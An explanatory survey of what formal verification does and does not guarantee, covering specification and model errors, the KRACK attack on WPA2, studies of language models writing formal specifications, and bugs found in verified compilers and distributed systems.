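# Formal proof and real-world safety: what verification does and does not guarantee

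## What a formal proof says about a running system

Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematics to prove that a model of a system has a stated property. Researchers have applied it to operating-system kernels, compilers, cryptographic libraries and the protocols behind secure web pages, and more recently to neural networks. A test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the expected one, whereas a proof covers every input the model allows, without running the program. An article in Communications of the ACM about AutoProof, an automatic verifier, warns readers that the "Verify" button executes nothing and uses no test cases; the tool works on the program text alone.

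The specification is a precise statement of the property that the proof must establish. The formal model is a mathematical description of the system, its environment and, where security is at stake, any attacker. The proof is about this description. A proof assumption is a condition that the proof relies on but does not establish. The proof checker is the program that accepts or rejects a formal proof. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the proof to apply to the running system, normally the compiler, the runtime, the hardware and the proof checker.

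### A correct proof of a faulty program

Binary search finds a key in a sorted array by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the key, and repeating. In outline, for an array `a` with `n` elements:

```
low = 0
high = n - 1
while low <= high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2, rounded down
    if a[mid] < key:    low = mid + 1
    elif a[mid] > key:  high = mid - 1
    else:               return mid
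return -1
```

The specification requires that any position the routine returns holds the key, and that the routine returns −1 only if the key is not in the array. The one obvious assumption is that the array is in ascending order.

The proof rests on a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time round the loop: if the key occurs in the array, it occurs somewhere from `low` to `high`. At the start this range is the whole array, so the invariant holds. If `a[mid]` is smaller than the key, everything to the left of `mid` is also too small because the array is in order, so the invariant still holds after `low` moves past `mid`. If `a[mid]` is larger, the same reasoning applies to moving `high` below `mid`. Every round either returns or shrinks the range, so the loop ends, and once the range is empty the key cannot be in the array. According to McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of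 Program Verification*, Alan Turing and John von Neumann each used this style of argument on a small program well before Robert Floyd gave it a general form in 1967.

The argument needs `mid` to lie between `low` and `high`, since otherwise `a[mid]` may not exist. This is trivially true in ordinary integer arithmetic, because the average of two numbers lies between them.

In his textbook *Programming Pearls* (1986), Jon Bentley proved such a program correct by hand and then tested it. He had written in his Communications of the ACM column (December 1983) that automated verification was, with few exceptions, still little more than talk. Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that Bentley's program contained a bug, and that his own version in Java's standard library had contained the same bug for about nine years before the bug broke a user's program.

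The fault is in the line that computes `mid`. A Java `int` has 32 bits and a maximum of 2,147,483,647, and a sum above the maximum wraps round to a negative number. Suppose a search has narrowed to the stretch of a very large array between `low` = 1.2 billion and `high` = 1.5 billion:

```
low + high                      =  2,700,000,000
after wrapping (subtract 2^32)  = −1,594,967,296
mid                             =   −797,483,648
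```

No array has a position −797,483,648, so Java stops with an error, and in C the outcome is unpredictable. A search that starts from position 0 in an array of 1.5 billion elements fails at its second step if the key is in the upper half, because `low` is then 750,000,000, `high` is 1,499,999,999, and their sum is too large. Tests had not exposed the fault because it needs an array of roughly a billion elements, a size that Bloch says was inconceivable in the 1980s.

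Bentley's reasoning is correct if integers have no upper limit, as is the case in some languages. Dasdan (2026) points out in *Binary Search Variants* that Python's standard library still computes the midpoint as the sum divided by two, which works because Python's integers can grow as large as needed. The same line of code, with the same proof behind it, is wrong in Java because Java's int type has a maximum value.

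A machine-checked proof could have missed the bug just as easily as the pencil-and-paper one. Dasdan wrote 21 correct routines, most of them searches, in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, which accepted them all. Dafny's standard integers are unbounded, like those in Bentley's proof. When Dasdan gave the verifier the faulty midpoint calculation, the only error it reported was for an assertion that `low + high` fits into 32 bits, which someone who already knew about the overflow had to add by hand.

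The fix is to compute `low + (high - low) / 2`, which never exceeds `high`. Bloch also offered a fix for C, but in 2008 a reader showed that it was not guaranteed to work either, because it still added two signed integers and the C standard leaves the result of signed overflow undefined.

### Five conditions between the proof and the deployed system

Every result in formal verification has the same form: model M has property P under assumptions A. In symbols,

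A ⇒ (M ⊨ P),

where ⊨ stands for "satisfies". For Dasdan's basic search, M is the routine as Dafny's rules define its behaviour, P is the two-part specification, and A says that the array is in order and its length fits into 32 bits. Anyone who wants to go from there to "the deployed system is safe" needs five further things to be true, and the proof supplies none of them.

P has to be what people want. If the key occurs several times, the specification above lets the routine return any of its positions, so a caller who needs the leftmost one will sometimes get a wrong answer from a correctly proved program. Dasdan shows that a search that returns at the first match it finds fails verification if the specification requires the leftmost match. The problem is worse in security, because nobody has a complete list of the properties to specify. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Software Security*,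 compares security properties to black swans, since people may not learn that a system needed one until an attacker exploits its absence.

The proofs also have to cover all the code that matters. The verification boundary separates the code they cover from the code that people trust without them. Dasdan's proofs cover the Dafny routines but not the Python versions that a reader might copy, which were matched to the Dafny text by careful writing and some 9,500 tests. Sometimes the proved version is not in use anywhere. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, discuss a security proof for WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections. The analysts added a message to the protocol so that standard proof techniques would apply, and it is unclear to outsiders what the proof implies for the original protocol.

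The checker must also be sound, meaning that it never accepts a false statement. Dafny passes its proof obligations to Z3, a separate automated theorem prover, so anyone who relies on the result relies on both programs. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), a newsletter article, rates checker bugs as far rarer than the other causes of failure. It also mentions that most verification tools let users temporarily mark a statement as true, and that they can forget to go back and prove it.

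M has to contain every behaviour that is relevant to P. The model of the search failed this requirement because it had no wrapping integers. Every model leaves things out, and whether an omission does harm depends on the property. Murray and van Oorschot give an example from a proof that programs on an ARM processor stay isolated from one another. The processor's manual calls certain results "unknown" and allows them to vary from moment to moment, while the formal model represents them all by one fixed constant. This probably makes no difference to isolation. But the same model would almost certainly allow a proof that some instruction always gives the same unknown value, and there is no reason to believe that of a real chip. An unmodelled channel is a way for information to pass that the model does not represent. The usual example is running time, which the well-known information-flow proofs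 for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, leave out.

Finally, the assumptions A have to hold when the system is in use. If a caller passes an unsorted array to a verified search that assumes sorted input, the search may report that a key is missing when it is there. Computer Things lists assumptions that programmers seldom write down: there is enough memory, no other process changes the data during the run, the compiler and hardware work correctly, and an outside service keeps its response format. Any of these can stop being true years after the proof, even if the proved code hasn't changed.

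The conditions overlap. Computer Things classifies the binary-search bug under wrong properties but acknowledges in the same article that it could equally be called a broken assumption that integers cannot overflow. It is classified under the model here because Dasdan's and Bentley's specifications could both stay unchanged. The label matters little as long as someone is responsible for comparing the program's arithmetic with the machine's.

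### Deductive and inductive claims

Murray and van Oorschot give the general reason why a proof alone cannot establish that these conditions hold. A proof is deductive because it derives statements about an abstraction from axioms by rules of logic. "This server keeps its secrets" is an inductive statement, no matter what evidence supports it, because it is about the empirical world and rests on observation.

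No observation of a running system can refute a sound proof, because the proof is about a formal model of that system. For example, row-hammer attacks flip bits in a memory cell by accessing other cells very rapidly. If someone carries out such an attack on a formally verified system, the theorem remains true of the model, in which a cell changes only when a program writes to it. The attack shows that the model did not describe the machine accurately. Deduction can still support an empirical claim, and modellers can learn from a successful attack what to add.

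Murray and van Oorschot classify assumptions by whether anyone can act on them. Environmental assumptions concern configuration and deployment, so the operator can enforce them, though this sometimes has drawbacks. The seL4 information-flow proofs require the operator to disable the delivery of device interrupts, so device drivers must repeatedly check the hardware for events. An operator who needs interrupts and only wants to keep programs out of each other's memory gets no assurance from the theorem as stated. A weaker theorem covering that case may well be provable, but nobody had proved it when Murray and van Oorschot wrote.

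The operator cannot control whether assumptions about the attacker hold. These assumptions also create a moral hazard, because an analyst who is struggling to complete a proof can do so by assuming a less capable attacker. Domain hypotheses are assumptions about the surrounding world that the system cannot enforce. The most important is that the hardware behaves as documented, which Row-hammer shows is sometimes false.

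Specialists usually call a system "secure" if it withstands attackers with specified powers of computation and observation, but the public takes the word to mean that the system withstands every possible attack. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 together with words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the seL4 project explains in its FAQ why its proofs do not guarantee this.

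A proof shortens the list of things to worry about. Gerwin Klein, one of the people behind seL4, told a general audience in 2009 that the proof takes 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation" and leaves an auditor with the assumptions. That seems the right way to value a proof, but it doesn't settle how much assurance remains if one assumption on a long list fails. Murray and van Oorschot know of no way to measure this for a large system. It can be worked out for binary search, because in an array of up to 2³⁰ elements the sum of two positions never exceeds the 32-bit maximum, so Bentley's argument still covers every array of that size or smaller. Few large proofs have such a clear boundary between the cases they still cover and the cases they don't.

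### The critiques of 1979 and 1988

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that verification would never do for software what proof does for mathematics. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process in which colleagues read the proof, retell it, use the result elsewhere and find mistakes along the way. Verifications of programs have no comparable readership. De Millo and his co-authors added that real programs keep changing, that their specifications are complicated, and that success with small algorithms does not carry over smoothly to large systems.

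Some practitioners welcomed the article. In a letter to the editor in the same journal in November 1979, Pomerantz, a manager of business computing, wrote that he was grateful for the explanation of why he should not look for formal proofs of his company's programs. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who worked on proofs of concurrent programs, wrote a reply. In a later note on that reply, he says the article made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions. His main complaint is that it contrasted sensible engineers who ignore verification with a view that only verification's most naive advocates held, though he concedes that there were quite a few of them.

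Later work has made part of the critique out of date. Proof checkers do the line-by-line reading that colleagues would not, and the verified kernels and compilers of the past two decades are much larger than textbook algorithms. The critique's point about specifications has lasted better. A machine can confirm that a theorem follows, but a person still has to work out what the theorem means. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, told Murray and van Oorschot that he had to work for about a week to understand the main seL4 theorem well enough to lecture on it. Murray and van Oorschot also repeat the 1979 article's remark that proofs about software rest on many more assumptions than proofs in pure mathematics.

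The philosopher James Fetzer made a more radical objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that an algorithm is a logical structure, so deduction applies to it. A program, in his view, is a causal model of that structure that makes a physical machine behave in a certain way, and deduction cannot establish what a physical machine will do. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable and generally applicable guarantee of performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

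The replies to Fetzer were angry. The letter *Editorial Process Verification* accused him of misrepresenting the field's goals, since verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee, and criticised the journal for publishing his article. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a short refutation. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. Every program satisfies a trivially true specification, which can be proved in a single step of logic, so program verification is possible. This argument refutes the bare claim of impossibility but does not address Fetzer's worry about hardware, because a trivially true specification places no demand on the hardware.

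The two sides were closer in substance than their tone suggests. In a later online exchange, Fetzer insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics, and his opponents disclaimed the absolute guarantee he had attacked. Thirty years later, Murray and van Oorschot start from his premise that deduction alone can establish nothing about a physical machine, but they do not conclude that verification is futile. They observe that civil engineers also calculate with idealised models of steel and load, and that nobody describes a bridge as "formally verified".

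## Errors in the specification

A verifier compares a program only with its specification. If the specification doesn't match what the person who requested the program had in mind, a correct proof establishes the wrong property. The software engineer Barry Boehm gave the field its standard wording for this distinction in the 1980s, describing verification as building the product right and validation as building the right product.

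### Specifying a sort

Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires the output to be in increasing order:

```
for all positions i < j:   output[i] <= output[j]
```

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out in *claimcheck* that if a specification requires only that the output list be sorted, a program can satisfy it by ignoring its input and returning an empty list, which has no elements out of order. A verifier that accepts this program is working correctly, because the program meets the specification.

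The missing condition is that the output must be a permutation of the input, with the same values occurring the same number of times:

```
for every value v:   count(v, output) = count(v, input)
```

The counts are necessary because a condition that only required the same values to occur in both lists would allow a program to turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3.

Suppose a specification requires a sorting program's output to be in order and to contain the same elements as the input. For a list of whole numbers, these two conditions allow exactly one output, but for records they can allow several. If a mailbox is in date order and its owner sorts it by sender, most people would expect each sender's messages to stay in date order, a property called stability, but a program that shuffles each sender's messages also meets both conditions. The conditions don't limit the running time either. A program could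 try the possible orderings one by one until it finds a sorted one. Twenty elements have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so at a billion per second this could take 77 years.

Whether these gaps matter depends on how the code is used. Stability makes no difference to someone sorting plain numbers, but the verifier cannot determine from the code who will call it.

### Omissions, wrong definitions and empty theorems

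A specification can omit a requirement, contain a wrong constant or definition, or have a precondition so strong that the theorem covers little or nothing. It can also accurately express a mistaken intention, as happened with Wi-Fi security.

The specification that allows the empty-list sort omits a requirement, and *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) gives a similar example, a Dafny routine that should return all the elements two arrays have in common. Its specification requires every element of the result to be in both arrays, but not every shared element to be in the result. If a programmer deletes the `if` block that collects the elements, the routine always returns an empty list and still passes verification. Repairing the postcondition requires replacing a one-way implication with an equivalence. *MutDafny* also cites a study by Fonseca and colleagues, who found 16 faults in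 three formally verified distributed systems, some of them caused by incorrect or incomplete specifications.

A wrong constant can be hard to see. Amster and colleagues show a Dafny contract for a method that should remove the first element of an array `a` and return the rest as `c`:

```
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

A Dafny slice excludes its upper bound, so this contract keeps everything except the last element. The correct slice is `a[1..]`, which drops the first. As written, the contract lets a program that removes the last element instead of the first pass verification. It comes from a benchmark whose designers deliberately introduced errors into correct examples, but accidental specification errors have also appeared in real verified code, including the cryptographic libraries libcrux and HACL*.

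The "provably correct" leftpad programs have a wrong definition. Leftpad adds a chosen character to the left of a string until the string reaches a given width, and a project called Let's Prove Leftpad collects formally verified versions of it. Computer Things, whose author runs the project, reports on an article which argued that most and perhaps all of these versions have bugs. They prove that the output's length is the larger of the requested width and the original length:

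len(leftpad(c, n, s)) = max(n, len(s))

Users want padded text to line up on the screen, but its length in characters only roughly predicts whether it will. In Unicode, the standard for encoding text, "é" can be stored as an "e" followed by a separate accent mark. A program that counts these as two characters and pads to a width of five adds three dashes, so the result fills only four columns. The shortfall is larger for Hebrew letters with several marks.

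Computer Things gives several reasons why nobody proved the stronger property, alignment. The core Unicode specification is 1,243 pages long, so a proof about alignment would be very hard. How to state the property is also unclear, because alignment depends on the font. Five vertical bars and five capital Ms are strings of the same length, but they often have different widths. Proofs about image classifiers use a similar proxy when they replace "looks the same to a person" with a numerical distance between images.

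A precondition describes the inputs on which the program has to work. For a program p, the verifier proves

for all x: Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, p(x)),

where Post relates the input to an acceptable output. The stronger the precondition, the fewer inputs the theorem covers. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate this with a search whose precondition requires a strictly increasing array. This excludes 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, which is a valid sorted array. At the extreme, no input satisfies the precondition, for instance because one clause requires the array to be empty and another requires it to contain the key. The implication is then true of every program, including one that crashes. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous, and researchers were building tools to detect vacuous results by the early 2000s. A contradiction is fairly easy to catch, because the author can be asked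 for one input that satisfies the precondition. That question doesn't expose a precondition that only excludes arrays with duplicates.

### WPA2 and the key reinstallation attack

WPA2 is a security protocol for Wi-Fi. Matthew Green (2017), in *Falling through the KRACKs*, explains that it protects data with two separate mechanisms. One is a layer that encrypts the packets. The other is the four-way handshake, which gives the client and the access point a fresh key for that layer. Both sides start with a shared secret, which on a home network comes from the password. In outline:

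1. The access point sends the client a random number.
2. The client picks its own random number and computes a session key from the two numbers and the secret. It sends back its number with a code that only someone who knows the secret could have produced.
3. The access point computes the same session key and sends a confirmation.
4. The client acknowledges the confirmation and installs the key, which means that it passes the key to the encryption layer and sets the packet counter to its starting value.

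The encryption layer uses the session key and the packet's number to generate a stream of bits K, and combines K with the message P by exclusive-or to get the encrypted packet C. If two packets have the same key and the same number, they also have the same K, which cancels out:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ K) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

The encryption layer is secure only if packet numbers never repeat under the same key. If two messages share a key and packet number, an eavesdropper who knows or can guess one message can read the other.

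Changhua He and colleagues published a security proof for the handshake in 2005. Its central result, as summarised in Vanhoef's slides *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), was that the negotiated key stays secret. The proof also covered authentication, so each side could be sure of the other's identity. The encryption layer had a separate security proof. Neither proof covered when a client should install the key or what should happen if it installed the same key twice.

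That can happen because radio messages get lost. If an access point receives no acknowledgement, it sends its confirmation again, and a client that received the confirmation twice would reinstall the key and reset the packet counter. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) describes an attack that exploits this, known as KRACK. The attacker sits between the two devices and holds back the client's acknowledgement. The client completes its side of the handshake and starts to send data in packets 1, 2 and 3. The access point repeats its confirmation, the attacker lets it through, and the client resets its counter. The client then numbers its next packets 1, 2 and 3 again, under the same key.

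Everything that He and colleagues had proved about the handshake remained true while an attacker read the traffic. The attacker never learned the session key or the password, and both devices were who they claimed to be. In a conference talk, Vanhoef said that the handshake and the encryption had each been proven secure, but that nobody had proved the combination secure.

In the case of KRACK, the theorem accurately stated what people wanted from a key exchange, which was a secret key shared with the right partner. They mistakenly thought this was enough for secure encryption, which also required that the handshake never restart the encryption layer's counter. KRACK could also count as an omission, or as a fault in the model, which did not represent key installation.

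Manufacturers patched their devices, but for some years there was no formal argument that the patches worked. Cremers and colleagues (2020) supplied one in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*. The analysis took about twelve person-months, much of which went into understanding the standard, which runs to more than three thousand pages. Their model includes key installation and lets the attacker exploit repeated packet numbers. They found that the KRACK attacks work in the model when the countermeasures are left out, and proved that the session keys remain secure when suitable countermeasures are included. Reproducing the attacks makes the security proof more credible, because it shows that the model can represent what the earlier proofs did not cover.

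### Specifications written by language models

Language models have become good at writing code that meets a given specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and found that off-the-shelf models produced verified code for 82% of those in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the Rust language) and 27% in Lean (a proof assistant). But according to Amster and colleagues, the benchmark's creators checked specifications by hand and judged roughly one in ten too weak and another one in six a poor translation of the original task.

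Agarwal and colleagues asked models to write a precondition and a postcondition in Verus for each of 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. Each model worked as an agent that could run the verifier and revise its draft, with a limit of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. A specification counted as correct only if it gave the right verdict on every test. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%, while three open models succeeded on between 21.5% and 25.5%. Most of the errors did not come from misunderstanding the problem. Of 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification, it wrote a correct Python program for 153.

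*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores. Yang and colleagues asked six models to write specifications for 164 short Python tasks in Rocq, another proof assistant. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 28.05% passing, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, with 1.22%. To pass, a specification had to accept every correct example, and a language model had to prove each acceptance formally. Only 30.49% of the researchers' own carefully reviewed specifications passed the same test. The best model therefore scored nearly as well as the researchers, and many of the failures must reflect the weakness of the prover. The study is better evidence of how the models rank than of how often their specifications are wrong.

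Both studies started from problems with known correct answers. In practice, people verify a program because they don't know whether it is correct. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recreated this situation with 903 incorrect C programs that people had submitted to programming contests. They gave the models each problem and program, without saying that the program was wrong, and asked for a specification in ACSL, a specification language for C. Because the programs were wrong, they should fail verification against a faithful specification.

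| Outcome for 903 incorrect programs | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful to the problem; verification fails | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Unfaithful; verification fails anyway | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Copies the program's error; verification passes | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Too weak to expose the error; verification passes | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Unclassified | 82 | 303 | 116 |
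| Invalid ACSL | 413 | 176 | 390 |

Each model produced a faithful specification for about a quarter of the programs. This is probably an underestimate for GPT-5.5, which often wrote specifications too complex to classify automatically. The classification is also approximate because it relies on test runs, and it agreed only moderately with human judgement on a sample. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' thinking mode, so these models may be able to do better.

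An outcome is most dangerous when verification passes, because the user then gets a proof for a faulty program. This happened for 33 of the 903 programs with GPT-5.5 and for 83 with GPT-5.4-mini. In most of these cases, the model had copied the program's mistake into the specification.

In a related test on 500 correct programs, the models' specifications passed verification 22.7% of the time when the models were given only the code, but 18.5% when they were also given the problem statement. One problem defines a growing diamond of cells step by step and asks how many cells it contains, and the program computes 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote a specification that repeated this formula. The verifier immediately proved that the program met it, but that proof shows little more than that the program computes its own formula. Given the problem statement as well, GPT-5.5 wrote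 the step-by-step definition, which was closer to the request, but the verifier could not prove that the formula matched it.

Amster and colleagues note that some tools for writing specifications keep whichever candidate the verifier accepts, which favours specifications that copy the code. When one model writes both the specification and the program, as in the benchmark of *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), an error in the specification can change what the program is supposed to do.

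### Ways of checking a specification

The most direct way to check a specification is to run it on examples. Agarwal and colleagues compile each specification into an ordinary program and test whether it accepts valid inputs and correct outputs and rejects invalid inputs and incorrect outputs. For example, if a search should return the leftmost match, the specification has to reject position 3 as the answer for key 20 in the array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. The rejection tests are essential. GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications passed all the acceptance tests on 76.6% of the problems, but the score fell by nearly 19 points when the rejection tests were included. Many of the rejection tests came from inputs that contestants had devised to break one another's programs. A specification can still pass every test and be wrong on an input that no test covers.

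Authors can also try to prove consequences that a correct specification should have. For example, a sorted list should have the same length as the original. This follows from the permutation condition but not from the order condition alone, so a failed attempt to prove it would have exposed the empty-list problem. In a similar check for vacuity, the author looks for an input that satisfies the precondition, or asks the prover to derive a contradiction from it. This method works only for consequences that someone thinks to test, and a failed proof may just mean that the prover is too weak.

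Amaral and colleagues' mutation-testing tool makes small changes to a verified Dafny program, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or deleting a statement, and reruns the verifier. If the changed program still passes, the specification may be too weak. They applied the tool to 794 programs, examined 284 of the surviving changes by hand, and found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code. Many changes survive because the altered program behaves exactly like the original, and a person has to identify these. IronSpec, an earlier tool, strengthens the specification instead of changing the program. If the program still verifies, it does more than the original specification required. IronSpec found two faults in 14 methods this way. Neither technique can detect a wrong requirement that appears in both the specification and the program, as in the leftpad programs.

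An author can check a specification by comparing it with a second one, written independently. If a prover shows that the two are equivalent, any error must be in both. This takes a lot of work. Yang and colleagues needed several person-weeks to write and review reference specifications for their 164 short tasks. Independence is also hard to achieve. Contributors to Let's Prove Leftpad worked separately, but most of them chose a definition of length that fails on the same kind of text.

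Amster and colleagues have one language model translate the specification back into plain English without seeing the request, and another compare the translation with the request. Withholding the request is meant to keep it from influencing the translation. The researchers scored the method by averaging the share of faithful specifications it accepted and the share of faulty ones it rejected. It scored 87.9% to 93.1% across four formal languages, against 79.6% to 84.0% for a single model given the specification and the request without further guidance. The advantage may not last, because in a variant of the method it almost disappeared with the strongest judge they tried. Mathesis, an earlier study, found that back-translation did worse than direct comparison. Asking a model directly can also fail. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications, it approved 49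 of the 191 that their tests had shown to be wrong.

Incomplete automated checks can still be useful. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J, a collection from large Java projects.

People can also read the specification themselves. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues that people should focus on reading the statement of a theorem, since it is usually far shorter than the proof. He adds that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof. His main example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line. Specifications of real systems are rarely so short, and the reader has to check every definition they depend on, including any that someone has altered to deceive.

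All these methods compare the specification with something else somebody has written or thought of: examples, expected consequences, a program, another specification or a request in English. If both reflect the same misunderstanding, they will agree. Sometimes the person making the request has not decided what they want in every case. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) describes a tool that splits a request into separately testable requirements. In its example of finding the most frequent element in a list, one requirement is a rule for ties. A person who asks for the most frequent element may never have considered what should happen if two elements are equally frequent, and until somebody asks them, no specification of that case can be faithful or unfaithful to what they want.

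## The boundary between proved and unproved code

A proved sorting routine needs other code to read the list from a file and write the result. It also depends on a compiler, libraries and an operating system. Proofs rarely cover all of this, so nearly every verified program in use has a verification boundary, which data crosses each time the program runs.

The unproved code takes several forms. A parser turns bytes from a file or a network into the data structures that the proved code expects. A wrapper gives a proved function a more convenient interface and handles any errors the function reports. A platform stub is a small piece of code for one kind of processor or operating system. For example, a stub may have to swap the bytes of a number, because some processors store the most significant byte first and others store it last. The runtime allocates memory and reads files for the program.

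Developers leave this code unproved partly to save work and partly because it depends on software that usually has no formal description. To prove something about a function that reads from the network, for example, they need a formal description of what the operating system does when the function requests data. If none exists, they write one from the documentation and trust it. Errors can therefore occur at the boundary because the unproved code has a bug, or because it works exactly as documented but the proof assumes different behavior.

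### Random testing of CompCert

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program specifies. A compiler has a front end that translates the source text into an internal form, a middle end that optimises that form, and a back end that produces instructions for a particular processor. In 2011, CompCert's proofs covered the optimisations but not all of the front end.

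*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes tests of CompCert and ten other compilers using Csmith, which generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. A compiler that disagreed with the others was probably wrong. The comparison works only if each program has a single correct output, so Csmith has to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the C standard, such as signed overflow, and 52 further cases where the standard leaves the compiler a choice. In three years the researchers reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, silently produced wrong code for at least one valid program.

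Six of CompCert's wrong-code bugs were in the unproved part of the front end. One of them affected this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }
```

In C, `1 && x` is a signed integer with the value 0 or 1. Since −1 is smaller than either, the function should return 1. CompCert 1.6 produced code that returned 0, which is the result an unsigned comparison would give, because −1 would be treated as 4,294,967,295. The proofs covered only the compilation steps after this mistake, so they guaranteed that CompCert faithfully compiled the wrong program. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proofs to C's implicit conversions.

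Two other bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction that reserved 44,432 bytes of stack memory, but the instruction's 16-bit field cannot hold an offset that large. The model omitted this limit on the assumption that the assembler, which encodes instructions as bits, would reject such values, and the assembler did reject them. The researchers also found a handful of inputs that crashed the compiler.

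"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reported no bugs in CompCert's middle end, although it found them there in every other compiler tested. As of early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only one in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors, after about six processor-years of testing. The result is impressive because the researchers had tuned Csmith to find middle-end bugs. It doesn't extend to features that Csmith never generated, such as floating-point numbers, unions, recursion and function pointers.

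John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later repeated the test on two newer versions of CompCert, using a million random programs for each. He found no bugs in CompCert, but the unverified compiler GCC failed on only one program in the first million, and neither GCC nor Clang failed on any in the second. The GCC and Clang developers had by then fixed many of the bugs that Csmith had exposed. The test could no longer distinguish CompCert from the best unverified compilers. That does not make them equally reliable, because testing leads developers to fix the bugs that the tests reach, while CompCert's proof also covers programs that no generator has produced.

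The proved part also had errors. Böhme cites work by Kang and colleagues, who found a bug in one of CompCert's verified analyses and another in a verified helper function. The proofs didn't expose the first bug because a specification was incomplete, and they didn't expose the second because they relied on a false axiom. A case missing from the specification also meant that a program compiled from several source files could behave differently from its source.

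### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several machines that exchange messages. If the machines hold copies of the same data, they need a protocol to keep the copies consistent when messages get lost or a machine crashes. Such protocols are hard to implement correctly.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi each make a group of servers behave like a single server, using the protocols MultiPaxos and Raft respectively. Chapar is a simple database designed to ensure that nobody sees an effect without its cause. The researchers read the code, wrote test cases, and ran the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets and simulated failures of the operating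 system. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Typical cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Communication code | 5 | The network delivers a message in pieces, twice or not at all |
| Disk code | 3 | A crash interrupts a write |
| Resource limits | 3 | A message is too large for its buffer |
| Specification | 2 | A required property is missing |
| Verification tools | 3 | The prover stops early and the tools report success |

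The eleven communication, disk and resource bugs were in what Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, which connects the proved code to the operating system. In many of them, the operating system behaved as its documentation allows. For example, Verdi's server was written as if a single read from a network connection always returned an entire request. The connection delivers a stream of bytes, so a read may return only part of a request, and the server crashed when it tried to decode that part.

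Chapar sent its updates by UDP, which can lose a packet or deliver it twice, but the algorithm it implements assumes a reliable network. Suppose one client sets a field to "NA" and then to "Request", and another client sees the request and posts a reply. If the network then delivers the "NA" update a second time, Chapar applies it again. A third client then sees the reply but not the request that prompted it, which Chapar was supposed to prevent.

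Verdi's recovery code had a worse failure. After a crash, a server restores its data from a snapshot file, but the code treated a file it couldn't open as one that didn't exist. A temporary error, such as too many open files, could therefore make the server silently answer clients as if the earlier operations had never happened.

One shim-layer bug is hard to place on either side of the boundary. It involved a function that Verdi's tools had generated from proved code, which listed the log entries a lagging server had missed. The function called itself once for each entry, so when a server was more than 500,000 requests behind, it ran out of stack memory and crashed the leading server. The definition of the list was correct, but the proof did not cover memory use.

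The specification bugs did not make any server misbehave. IronFleet's servers recognise duplicate requests and execute each request only once, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers disputed that this was a bug, because their definition of the consistency property did not include executing requests exactly once. They said they had known about the omission, but they added a comment to the source code to clarify the scope. In Chapar, a sample client contained an assertion that repeated the condition of the `if` statement around it, so it could never fail.

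IronFleet's build tool had a bug that could have affected every proof. It stopped reading the verifier's output after the message that gave the number of errors, so it missed a later message that the prover had crashed. It then treated the program as verified, even if the program asserted something false. The crash occurred in practice because IronFleet's distribution combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which prevented the prover from starting. None of the tool bugs was in the code that does the logical reasoning, where a fault would be more fundamental.

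The researchers looked specifically for mistakes in how the three systems implemented their protocols and found none. They attribute this to redundancy. A bug in a proved component survives only if the developers make a mistake in the program and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier, whereas a single mistake in the shim layer is enough to cause a bug.

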